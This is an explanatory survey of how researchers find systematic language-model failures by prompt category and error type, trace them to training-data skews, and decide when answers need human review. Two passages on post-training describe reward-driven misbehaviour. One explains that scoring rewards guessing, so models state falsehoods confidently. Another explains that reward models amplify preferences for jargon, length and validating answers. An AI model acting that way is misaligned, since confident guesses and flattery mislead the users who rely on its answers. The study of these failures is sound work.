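# Systematic failures of language models: finding them by prompt category, tracing them to training data, and deciding when people should review

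## What systematic failures and dataset biases are

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to produce a likely continuation of the text a user gives it, called the prompt. Developers usually report a model's quality as a single score, the share of questions it answers correctly on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers). Because this score is an average, it doesn't show that errors are concentrated in particular topics, formats and skills. Researchers can trace some of these concentrations to the data the model learned from.

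A model's average score on a benchmark can hide large differences between skills. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorted the competition mathematics problems in the MATH benchmark by the skill each requires. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, solved 75.1% of the problems about counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that need trigonometry in geometric figures.

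That model's successors solve far harder mathematics, but they still fail unevenly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 recent models 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four closely related variants. It then estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each. The estimate for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was 97.5% on arithmetic and rule-following and 69.9% on reading images. Such gaps are hard to predict by intuition, because the people who tried the candidate questions did worst on the mathematical and verbal ones and best on the images, while the models showed the reverse order.

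### Prompt categories and error types

A prompt category, which many papers call a slice, is a set of prompts that share a describable property, such as a topic, skill, format or language. A systematic failure is an error rate on a prompt category that is reliably higher than the model's overall error rate. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) gives a formal version in which the average error on the slice must exceed the average error on the whole population by a set margin, and the slice should be as coherent as possible.

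The definition requires a coherent category because anyone can pick fifty of a model's wrong answers at random and get a "category" with a 100% error rate, which is useless for predicting how the model will do on the next prompt. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) makes this point about randomly chosen images that a model has misclassified. The problem is less obvious when a search algorithm gathers the trigonometry problems that a model got wrong, leaves out the ones it got right, and labels the result "trigonometry". *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that models that do badly on automatically discovered slices often do not underperform on the complete category. Membership in a category therefore has to depend only on the prompt, not on the model's answer.

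An error type, by contrast, describes how an answer is wrong, such as through a miscalculation or an omitted element. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) distinguish 17 such types in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*. They argue for keeping these types separate from the question's subject because success on a problem shows competence at it, while failure can have many causes. A model that gets a differential equations question wrong may have misread the question, made an arithmetic mistake or applied the wrong rule.

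Prompt categories and types of error overlap. Object counting is a prompt category in *Humanity's First Exam*, where Kelly and colleagues report that 173 of 303 counting errors were near misses, typically off by one. Other types of error can occur in questions on any subject. *KLEAR* (2026), a study of Korean-language evaluation, sorted 5,808 wrong responses by cause. In 170 of them, a model had judged every answer option correctly but then ignored a "not" or an "except" in the question. Badly written questions can also make a category look weak. Another 342 of the wrong responses were not clearly the model's fault, because the question had a wrong answer key, ambiguous options or a typing error.

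A user can recognise the prompt category before the model answers, but can recognise the error type only after working out the correct answer. A rule about when to check an answer therefore has to be based mainly on categories, while error types are more useful to a developer deciding what to repair. Counts of error types are also less reliable than counts of errors, since they often come from an LLM judge, a language model that grades or classifies another model's answers. When Kelly and colleagues ran two different judges over the same failures, the judges agreed on the main cause in 84% of cases, but one labelled 40% of the failures as near misses and the other labelled 32%.

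### Coverage and error ratio

A high error rate does not by itself make a category important, since the category may be tiny. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, therefore use two measures. Let W be the set of prompts that the model gets wrong, C the set that it gets right, and G the category. Vertical bars stand for the number of prompts in a set, and ∩ for the prompts that two sets have in common:

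coverage(G) = |G ∩ W| / |W|

error ratio(G) = |G ∩ W| / |G ∩ C|

Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fall in the category. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers per correct answer in that category.

If a model gets 200 of 1,000 prompts wrong, its overall error rate is 20%. Suppose one category holds 100 of the prompts and 50 of the errors. Its error rate is 50/100, or 50%, its coverage is 50/200, or 25%, and its error ratio is 50/50, or 1.0. A person who checked every answer in this category would review a tenth of the model's answers and could catch a quarter of its errors. The other 150 errors would remain among the other 900 prompts, an error rate of about 17%.

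There is a trade-off between coverage and error ratio. The category "all prompts" covers every error, but its error ratio here is only 200/800, or 0.25, and it is too broad to act on. A category of four prompts with three errors has an error ratio of 3.0 but covers only 1.5% of the errors. The error ratio is easy to misread as an error rate. A ratio of 0.5 means one wrong answer for every two correct ones, which is an error rate of one in three. In general, a ratio r corresponds to an error rate of r/(1 + r). When a model gets every prompt in a category wrong, the ratio has no finite value.

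### Small samples and many tests

The word "reliably" matters in the definition of a systematic failure because a small category can have a high error rate by chance. Suppose a model's true error rate is 20% everywhere. In a category of ten prompts, the model will get four or more wrong about 12% of the time, which makes the category look at least twice as bad as the average. In a category of 100 prompts, the chance of 40 or more errors is below one in 100,000.

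The usual error bars are unreliable in these cases. The standard formula takes the observed error rate p over N prompts and extends the bar by 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N) on either side. If a model gets ten prompts out of ten right, the bar has zero width, even though ten prompts can't show that the model never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against this formula for any test with fewer than a few hundred items. It recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that works better in small samples. For ten correct answers out of ten, the 95% Wilson interval runs from an error rate of 0 to 28%. For four errors in ten, it runs from 17% to 69%, which includes the average rate of 20%. Large benchmarks can have the same problem, because each category needs its own calculation. The paper gives the example of FrontierMath, a set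 of about 300 very hard mathematics problems in 23 categories, some of which contain fewer than three problems.

Searching many categories for weak ones also produces false alarms. An analyst who tests 50 categories at the 5% level should expect about 2.5 false alarms even if no category is truly weak. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) considers comparing four models in pairs, which takes six tests. Even with so few, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 26% if the tests were independent. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they test many skills without a formal correction and leave any adjustment to the choice of threshold. Their contrast between combinations and trigonometry is one example picked from a large tree of skills, so part of the 26-point gap may be luck.

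One remedy is to find a pattern on some of the prompts and confirm it on others. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) does this with a procedure called JANUS. The analyst first fixes a list of yes/no properties, such as whether the prompt is long, and splits the prompts into two sets. On the first set, JANUS measures the gap in error rates between prompts with and without each property, and compares it with the gaps that appear when the yes/no labels are randomly shuffled. Any property that stands out must then show a gap of at least ten percentage points, in the same direction, on the second set.

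Repantis and colleagues tested JANUS on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. They created 160 artificial questions about linked tables and deliberately made some depend on a long chain of lookups. The model got 65% of those questions wrong and 7.5% of the rest, and JANUS easily confirmed the difference. On samples from two public benchmarks, however, none of the 48 candidate properties passed even the first step, and standard statistical corrections gave the same result. The model's errors there may still have been systematic, because the samples had only 115 and 150 prompts. In the researchers' simulations, the procedure confirmed a real gap of 15 points less than one time in ten at those sizes. A strict test avoids false alarms but misses more real failures, and collecting more prompts reduces both problems.

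### Four forms of dataset bias

Language models learn in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers adjust the model using instructions, preferences between answers, and rewards. A dataset bias is a skew in the data from either stage that a model can learn instead of the intended task. The skew can be in what is frequent, absent, correlated or rewarded. The term includes prejudice about groups of people, but also many other kinds of skew.

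Rarity is the simplest form of dataset bias. A person's birthday can't be inferred from their name, so a model can reliably give the date only if it was in the training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower bound on the error rate for arbitrary facts like this. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should give false answers on at least about 20% of birthdays. The bound holds even if every sentence in the training data is true.

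More recent evidence suggests that models can store rare facts but often fail to recall them when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) first tested whether models could supply a fact when shown the Wikipedia text leading up to it, and then whether they could answer ordinary questions about the same fact. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed the first test for 94.5% of facts from little-read pages and 99.5% of facts from popular ones. Of the facts it had evidently stored, it could directly recall only 63.3% of the rare ones, against 84.6% of the popular ones. Page views are only a proxy for rarity, since they do not measure how often a fact occurred in the training data.

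A second form is the spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) asked a model "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" and it answered "France". The question is nonsense, but its parts of speech come in the same order as those of "Where is Paris located?" The researchers further trained several open models on facts in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. The largest model then completed 94% of facts correctly in the familiar pattern, and 40% when the pattern came from another subject area. When the researchers replaced key words with their opposites but kept the familiar pattern, the model still gave the original answer 93% of the time. With nonsense wording it did so only 13% of the time, so the Paris question is an extreme case.

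A model can also be weak at a skill because its training data contains little relevant material. Someone who posts a photo from a stadium, for example, might write "at the game today!" without saying how many people are in it. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a web collection of some two billion captioned images, describe where one thing is in relation to another. By comparison, 3.2% contain the word "black". Models trained on LAION chose the correct spatial description from four options 26% to 31% of the time, when random guessing would score 25%, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

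Adding the missing material helped a little. Kamath and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5, an open model that handles both images and text, about 26,000 further training examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its score on a counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after the same number of ordinary examples. Misjudged positions and miscounted objects were also the two largest causes of current models' wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*. Gaps in training data may explain those errors too, but Kelly and colleagues tested only the models' answers, not their training data.

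The fourth form, skewed preferences or rewards, arises in post-training. Developers collect preference data, which are pairs of answers with the better one marked by a person or a model. They use these pairs to train a reward model, which scores new answers as the language model learns to produce ones that score highly. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 examples from one widely used preference dataset. When only one of the two answers had a list-like structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

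Reward models trained on this data strengthened these leanings. When Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to add jargon or vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges more than half the time. For list-like structure, they disagreed only about 15% of the time, so much of that preference reflects what people actually like. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer answers are slightly over-represented among the preferred ones and that training greatly enlarges this skew. The evidence on flattery is less clear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three preference datasets and finds that preferred answers are somewhat more validating on average, but often where agreement is appropriate. How strongly the data favors agreement varies with the topic, whether the user's claim is true, and how the annotators worked.

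Rewards can encourage false answers even without any bias in human preferences. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a person's birthday is right about once in 365 attempts, so it has a higher expected score than answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that this is one reason why models still state falsehoods confidently after post-training.

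### Where, why, and whether to check

Researchers studying these failures have to answer three questions: where a model fails, why it fails there, and whether a person should check its answers. With enough prompts, they can answer the first by counting errors, but the counts may not explain the cause. A model may do badly on obscure facts because the training text seldom mentioned them, or because questions about obscure facts are harder in other ways. To tell which, researchers need evidence about the training data or an experiment that changes it. Whether a person should check the answers depends on the stakes as well as the errors. Stringham and colleagues treat an error ratio of 0.5 as high enough to warn users about in their own tests, but note that a ratio of 0.33, or one wrong answer in four, could already justify a warning in medical diagnosis. Users can act on such a warning without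 knowing what in the training data caused the weakness.

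## Sorting recorded errors into categories

The easiest place to look for systematic failures is in existing test results. A benchmark run records every prompt, the model's answer and whether the answer was right. Researchers can use these records to write a weakness profile, a plain-language list of the categories on which a model does badly. They find the categories by grouping prompts by the skill each one requires, grouping wrong answers by the kind of mistake, or grouping prompts by which models fail on them.

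### Grouping by the skill a prompt requires

EvalTree, the method that revealed GPT-4o mini's trouble with trigonometry, first arranges a benchmark into a tree of skills. Zeng and colleagues build the tree in four steps:

1. A language model reads each question with its correct solution and writes a phrase naming the skill needed, leaving out the details of the question.
2. A second model turns each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers placed so that similar phrases lie close together.
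3. A clustering algorithm splits the embeddings into groups. It tries every number of groups from two to ten and keeps the split that separates them most cleanly. It then splits each group in the same way, until only single questions remain.
4. Working up from the bottom, a language model summarises the skills in each group as one broader skill.

These steps use each question's solution but not the tested model's answers, so a question's place in the tree does not depend on whether the model got it right. Some benchmarks supply only a final answer, and for these Zeng and colleagues used solutions written by GPT-4o mini, some of which may be wrong.

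EvalTree then looks for weak groups. The user sets an accuracy threshold, say 60%. Starting at the top of the tree, the program uses a binomial test to calculate, for each group, the probability of so few correct answers if the model's true accuracy were 60%. If this probability is below 5%, the group counts as weak.

A weak group may still be too broad to report. Suppose a model solves 49 of 100 algebra problems. If its true accuracy were 60%, it would score that low less than 2% of the time, so algebra counts as weak. But the model might have solved 34 of the 40 problems that need only the four basic operations, and only 15 of the 60 in abstract algebra. Reporting all of algebra as weak would then warn people about basic problems that the model usually gets right.

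EvalTree avoids this by checking each group's children, the subgroups directly below it in the tree. It reports a group only if every child with at least 20 questions is weak too. In the example, the model is not weak at basic operations, so EvalTree moves down a level and checks abstract algebra separately. After reporting a group, it does not search that group's subgroups, so no question appears under two weaknesses.

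Children with fewer than 20 questions cannot block a report, so a reported weakness may still contain a small pocket of easy problems. A group can qualify with only five questions, but with a 60% threshold the model would have to get all five wrong, because one correct answer raises the probability to about 9%.

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two earlier methods. TextDiff gives a language model one sample of questions that the tested model got right and one of questions it got wrong, then prompts it to suggest weaknesses that might explain the difference. It measures the tested model's accuracy on each suggested weakness and keeps those with the lowest accuracy. QualEval uses a language model to list a fixed number of skills, such as 20, for the whole benchmark. It assigns each question to some of these skills and reports the ones with the lowest accuracy. Neither method organizes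 skills into a tree, so they can't move from a broad skill to a narrower one.

In the first comparison, the researchers used each method to build a weakness profile from one part of a benchmark, then measured the models' accuracy on the rest. For MATH, they used 4,000 problems for the profile and 1,000 for the test. Two open models were less accurate on new problems testing the weaknesses reported by EvalTree than on those testing the weaknesses reported by the other methods. A similar test on real user requests gave the same result.

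That comparison can't show which weaknesses a method missed, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues therefore chose ten weaknesses by hand and simulated the results of a model that had them. They scored each method's profiles with F1, a measure that is high only when a method finds most of the true weaknesses and reports few false ones. For most profile sizes, EvalTree scored higher than either rival did at its best size. TextDiff had an advantage because it selected weaknesses using the same judgements about which questions belong to each weakness that the researchers used for scoring, but it still scored lower. Producing a profile of 20 weaknesses cost about 20 times as much with TextDiff as with EvalTree, and about eight times as much with QualEval.

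The profiles also generalized fairly well to other benchmarks. When the researchers placed questions from another mathematics test in the MATH tree, accuracy in the weak groups generally stayed below the chosen threshold. In a separate experiment, training data aimed at the reported weaknesses improved a model more than general mathematics data did.

A tree puts each question in only one place, but a request to make a cover letter funnier involves both humour and professional writing. *Language Models can Categorize System Inputs for Performance Analysis* (Sobhani, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) lets categories overlap. A language model reads batches of prompts and proposes categories. For each category, it then tries to decide which of 20 random prompts belong, and the method drops the category if the model can't decide on two or more. This removed "Synthesizing Knowledge from Hypothetical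 Constructs or Abstract Scenarios", which is too vague to apply. Finally, the method uses the model to check every prompt against every remaining category, and calculates the average performance in each.

Sobhani and colleagues applied the method to people's votes between answers from two 2024 models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus. They used 30% of the votes to find categories and the other 70% to score them. People preferred Llama's answer 52% of the time overall, but only 35% of the time when the task was to make a text more professional. They preferred it 60% of the time on requests for psychological insight, but the difference from Llama's average was not statistically significant.

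The method uses a language model to decide which prompts belong to a category, so the researchers compared its decisions with people's. When they showed annotators a category and two prompts, the majority chose the same prompt as Claude 3 Opus in 92% of 321 pairs. Agreement fell to 83% on the harder task of deciding whether a single prompt belonged. Misclassified prompts make a category's measured accuracy less reliable.

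### Grouping by the kind of mistake

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues sort errors by type using ErrorMap, a method in which an LLM judge reads each wrong answer alongside the question, the reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. The judge lists what a correct solution needs, checks the wrong answer against each requirement and gives the first major error a short name. It focuses on the first error because that error often causes mistakes in later steps.

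One problem in the study was to find all positive whole numbers a, b and c such that a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite found the three solutions, the three possible orders of 10, 10 and 1, but gave only one of them as its final answer. The judge named the error "Incomplete solution set".

ErrorMap next combines thousands of these names into a taxonomy. A language model reads a batch of names and proposes general error types, then revises the list as it reads further batches. After a final review, it assigns each name to one type. It can repeat the process within a type to produce narrower types.

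Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used this method to create ErrorAtlas, their fixed list of 17 error types for comparing models. They analyzed 7,049 wrong answers, about a tenth of the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets. The most common type was a missing required element, where the answer leaves out something the prompt asked for. It made up 15.6% of the errors and occurred in 82 of the 83 models. The researchers argue that omissions deserve more study.

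Omissions are clearly widespread, but their first place in the ranking depends on the choice of datasets. Of the 35 datasets, 14 test whether a model can call software tools correctly and eight are medical. On three benchmarks of difficult exam and competition questions, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH, omissions accounted for only 8% of errors:

| Error type | All 35 datasets | Three exam and competition benchmarks |
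|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% | 8% |
| Misread instructions | 11.5% | 6% |
| Logical reasoning | 9.1% | 35% |
| Wrong identification | 9.0% | 12% |
| Computation | 8.5% | 22% |
| Output format | 7.7% | under 1% |

The ranking also depends on how broadly each type is defined. ErrorAtlas separates logical errors from incomplete reasoning, which accounts for another 5.0% of errors across all the datasets. Combined, the two types would be nearly as common as omissions. When the researchers repeated the analysis with reworded instructions and a larger sample, the new taxonomy split omissions into several types, including missing content and mismatched tone.

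Some recorded omissions are debatable. One medical dataset included the prompt "what does tasmar contain". GPT-4o named the active ingredient of this Parkinson's drug and explained what the drug does. The reference answer also listed 13 inactive ingredients, such as talc, so the judge recorded an omission. Whether the answer was inadequate depends on why the person asked.

The evidence that the judge names errors correctly is mixed. A second language model accepted about 91% of its explanations. The second model also preferred the assigned error type to a randomly picked one 92% of the time, but that is an easy comparison. In a harder test, the researchers reran the judge with differently worded instructions and examined 100 pairs of names for the same wrong answers. In 25 of the pairs, the two names described different errors. Individual labels are therefore less dependable than the overall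 list of types. But when the researchers used a smaller model and half as many errors, they recovered only about half of the types on the original list.

### Do similar models make similar mistakes?

Two models with the same score can need different repairs. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) studied answers that must follow a schema, a set of format rules, so that another program can read them. A rule might require a name to start with a lower-case letter and contain at most 31 characters. When a GPT-5.6 model had to turn a street address into such a name, it wrote "888_7th_avenue", which breaks the rule because it starts with a digit.

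Verma collected 3,997 attempts by nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, of which 1,126 failed. A program with fixed rules classified the failures, so the labels did not depend on an LLM judge. Three of the models failed at similar rates, with overlapping error bars:

- GPT-4o mini failed in 13.6% of attempts. In two-thirds of these failures, the main problem was text that did not fit a required pattern.
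- Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 15.7%. In 64% of these failures, the main problem was text over a length limit.
- GPT-4o failed in 16.0%. In 73% of these failures, it returned the schema itself instead of an answer that followed it.

Raising the length limits would help Sonnet 4.6 far more than GPT-4o. Verma confirmed the benefit for Sonnet 4.6 by rechecking the same 178 stored answers against a schema with higher limits. All 18 length failures disappeared, reducing total failures from 28 to 10.

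The same model can also fail differently on different tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 failed at similar rates on financial questions (about 21% of attempts) and general-knowledge questions (about 22%). On the general-knowledge questions, 81% of its failures came from wrapping the answer in code-block markers, which the checking program couldn't read. On the financial questions, this caused only 25% of the failures, and the most common problem was length. An error profile therefore describes a model on a particular task with a particular set of rules.

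A single label can also hide a second error. Verma removed the code markers from 681 wrapped answers and checked them again, and only 48% passed. Most of the others were too long. Claude Haiku 4.5 had wrapped all 475 of its first attempts, and the error message it received mentioned only the unreadable format. It soon dropped the markers, but in 24 cases it ran out of retries because a field was still too long, as it had been from the start. ErrorMap records only the first major error in an answer, so its counts can also miss later errors.

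Fixed rules still leave some doubt about the labels. Verma classified 100 failures by hand without seeing the program's labels and agreed with the program on 69. In 18 of the 31 disagreements, Verma could not confirm by eye that a piece of text was too long. The program had not misapplied its definitions in any of the 31. For properties such as length, a program's count is more reliable than a person's reading.

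In mathematics, by contrast, models from the same family make very similar kinds of mistakes. In *CRITICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers to school and competition problems from three small Qwen models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They used a language model to label the errors, ranked the error types by frequency, and then did the same for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

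The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.88 for the Llama family. Between small models of one family and the large model of the other, it was only 0.46 or 0.43. All the models answered problems from the same two benchmarks, so the difficulty of the problems alone can't explain why the similarity was stronger within families.

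This similarity is useful because collecting errors from small models takes little compute. Wu and colleagues gave a larger Qwen model five examples of small models' mistakes, each with a written critique. Its accuracy on MATH was 59.2%, compared with 55.3% when it received five ordinary worked examples.

Verma's results suggest that models in the same family don't always fail in similar ways. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini belong to the same generation but usually broke different formatting rules. Sonnet 4.6 never wrapped its answer in code markers in 502 attempts, but this was Sonnet 5's most common failure. Wu and colleagues compared only two families, using models of different sizes from the same or neighbouring releases. Their finding may not carry over to formatting or to a family's next generation.

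### Grouping by which models fail together

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups prompts that are hard for the same models, even if the prompts look unrelated. Saban lists affiliations with the University of California, Berkeley, and Patronus AI, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems.

Saban started with 2,664 tasks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Four recent models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, attempted all of them, and Saban kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of the four failed. Each task received a signature of 18 numbers, recording whether each of 18 models passed or failed it. An algorithm then sorted the tasks into 25 groups, mainly by the similarity of their signatures, with a small weight given to their wording. A language model named each group after reading five examples.

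The main use of the groups is to find a new model's weaknesses with few tests. To check how well this works, Saban left out one model at a time, rebuilt the groups from the other 17, and gave the left-out model a small selection of tasks spread across the groups. Saban then ranked the groups from the model's weakest to its strongest and compared this ranking with the one from the model's full results.

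The measure of agreement was Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of groups and checks whether the two rankings put them in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and unrelated rankings have a tau of about 0. With 25 groups there are 300 pairs, so a tau of 0.81 means that about 272 pairs are in the right order. A tau of 0.34 means that about 201 are, when guessing would get 150. These were the results for 50 tasks spread across the groups and for 50 random tasks:

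| How the tasks were chosen | 10 tasks | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Spread across the original benchmarks | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Most informative tasks first | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Spread across FailureScope's groups | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Random choice is a weak baseline. Spreading 50 tasks across the original benchmarks scores 0.64 and requires no new groups. With 100 tasks, spreading them this way does slightly better than FailureScope, and with 500 tasks FailureScope is barely ahead of random choice. The grouping therefore helps mainly when testing is too expensive to run more than 50 tasks. Even that advantage is uncertain, since FailureScope's score falls from 0.81 with 50 tasks to 0.74 with 100. The method is also meant to test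 at least three tasks from every group, which for 25 groups would take 75 tasks rather than 50.

Saban also used the most similar of the other models to predict which groups a left-out model would mostly fail. The predicted failure rate was higher for a group the model mostly failed than for one it mostly passed with probability 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a simple majority vote of the other models. Like the similarity within Qwen and Llama, this suggests that weaknesses found in one model can guide the testing of a related one.

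It is less clear what the tasks in each group have in common. A second language model checked an earlier version with 15 groups and judged that only 55% of the sampled tasks matched their group's name. The match rate was 93% for arithmetic groups but 30% for parts of the largest group. Users also can't place a new prompt in a group from its text alone, because the groups depend mostly on how models performed. The groups are therefore more useful for choosing test questions than for warning people about particular kinds of prompt.

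Missing data may have created some of the groups. Twelve of the 18 models had results for only three of the six benchmarks, and 55% of the entries in the signatures were blank. Saban filled each blank with that model's average. Two tasks with the same blanks therefore look alike in those positions, even if the models would have performed differently on them.

Faulty grading may be a larger problem. All four recent models failed 453 of the 500 tasks from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programs. Yet on HumanEval, a similar benchmark, only 29 of 164 tasks had even one failure among the four models. All four also failed 356 of 500 general-knowledge questions from MMLU. In one group about business governance, GPT-5.4 failed 96% of the questions, while Llama 3 70B, a much older model, failed 7%. A mistake in reading or grading the newer models' answers would explain this pattern better than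 a lack of knowledge. Such a mistake would affect most of the groups, because three-quarters of the hard tasks come from MBPP and MMLU.

In a smaller study, Saban used the method to sort 363 conversation tests by how five models performed. In the largest group, with 162 tests, all five models failed, mostly in the longest conversations. In another group of 21, only GPT-5.4 failed, nearly always on the opening message, and Saban thinks the testing software was probably at fault. Grouping tests by shared failures can therefore help expose a broken test, provided that someone examines the groups before treating them as model weaknesses.

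### What recorded errors cannot show

None of these methods can find a weakness that the benchmark does not test. Saban's six benchmarks contain no images, long documents or tasks that require software tools, so a model could fail badly at all three and the groups would not show it. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues left out many tasks in which a model gives only a short label, because the judge cannot locate the mistake without an explanation. If a category has no recorded errors, the model may handle it well or may never have been tested on it. Researchers therefore need to report how many prompts they tested in each category, including categories with no errors.

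A low score can also result from how people or programs judge the answers. Zeng and colleagues used EvalTree on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In a group that EvalTree described as ethical and sensitive communication, two small models from 2023 ranked well above GPT-4. Many of the prompts in this group were requests for toxic content, and voters tended to prefer models that complied. GPT-4 appeared weak because it refused requests that its developer wanted it to refuse.

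The records also don't show why a model fails. Two language models labelled the 15 groups in the earlier version of FailureScope and disagreed about the kind of failure in four. In each of those four, one labelled it faulty reasoning and the other missing knowledge. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues give the example of a model that writes that messenger RNA carries amino acids to the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. The model may have learned a false fact, or it may have learned the roles of two molecules correctly and mixed them up.

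Causes in training are even harder to identify. Wu and colleagues suggest that models in the same family make similar mistakes because they share training data and design, but they did not test this explanation.

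## Searching for failures with new prompts

Writing new prompts lets researchers test what a benchmark leaves out and follow up a surprising mistake with more questions of the same kind. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, turned school mathematics problems into templates and filled each one with about 100,000 combinations of names and numbers. One problem asks how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue. The blue fraction was 2/7 in 82% of the failures on this problem by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. In one attempt, the model correctly worked out that the juggler had 84 golf balls, then calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. A benchmark with a single version of the problem would probably use another fraction and miss the weakness.

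This way of testing language systems goes back to CheckList, a method that *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted from software engineering. A tester lists capabilities, such as handling negation, and writes very simple examples of each. The tester also edits existing sentences in ways that should either leave the answer unchanged, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline, or push it in a known direction. In 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial programs from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that judge whether a text is positive or negative. All three failed on at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Two research models had scored 92% and 94% on the benchmark sentences that contained a negation, but they failed 74% and 30% of simple sentences with a few neutral words between the negation and the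 praise.

In a two-hour trial, participants who used CheckList found about six significant bugs each, compared with about two for those who worked without it. CheckList still relied on people to think of the tests. More recent methods have a language model write the questions and use the results to decide what to ask next.

### How ProbeLLM chooses its next question

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, start with questions from an existing benchmark and run them until the tested model has failed a few. From then on, a second language model, the generator, writes the questions. Each new question builds on an earlier one, so together they form a branching tree. Before each question, the program chooses between two kinds of search:

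- Broad search looks for new topics. The program groups the existing questions by similarity, picks a typical one from each group, and tells the generator to write about something different from all of them.
- Local search varies a single question, for example by substituting another name or attribute.

Local search is needed because one wrong answer may depend on an incidental detail. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reworded multiple-choice questions that the open model Qwen3-32B had answered correctly, and presented the options in four orders. Of the 32 rewordings that caused a failure in at least one order, 28 did so in only one, and none did so in all four.

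Huang and colleagues support local search with a short calculation. If each variation of a failed question independently has at least probability p of failing, then the probability that at least one of n variations fails is at least 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.3 and five variations, that is 83%. They treat the extra failure as confirming a pattern, but it is weak evidence. A model that gets 20% of all questions wrong at random has no systematic failure, yet it would fail at least one of five variations 67% of the time.

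To decide where to search next, the program gives each branch a score:

score(v) = p̂(v) + β × √(ln N(u) / N(v))

Here v is a branch and u is the point in the tree from which it grows. N is the number of questions the generator has written from each, with a minimum of 1. The term p̂(v) is the share of the branch's questions the model got wrong. The square root is a bonus for branches the program has rarely tried, and β sets how much the bonus counts.

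Suppose β is 1 and the generator has written 20 questions. Local search produced 15 of them, and the model got nine wrong. Broad search produced five, and the model got two wrong.

| Search | Failure rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 9/15 = 0.60 | √(ln 20 / 15) = 0.45 | 1.05 |
| Broad | 2/5 = 0.40 | √(ln 20 / 5) = 0.77 | 1.17 |

The program chooses broad search, despite its lower failure rate. If the model answers the next broad question correctly, the score for broad search drops to 1.046, just below local search's 1.051, and the program switches back to local search. With β at 0.5, it would have chosen local search from the start. After choosing a tree, the program uses the same rule to pick which question in that tree to build on.

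### Checking the reference answers

A search for wrong answers also tends to find faulty questions, because a correct answer looks like a failure if the reference answer is wrong. ProbeLLM therefore asks only questions with a definite answer and lets the generator search the web and run Python code to work it out. If the code fails, the generator can retry up to three times before the program discards the question. An LLM judge, GPT-5.2, then compares the tested model's answer with the reference.

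Five annotators with a background in computer science checked samples of the results. They rated about 94% of the questions as answerable and 96% as unambiguous, and accepted 94% of the reference answers. They agreed with every judge verdict they reviewed. The 6% of reference answers they rejected matter most for strong models. If a model's recorded error rate is 29%, and every faulty reference answer counts as a failure, about a fifth of its recorded failures could come from faulty references.

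### From failures to a description

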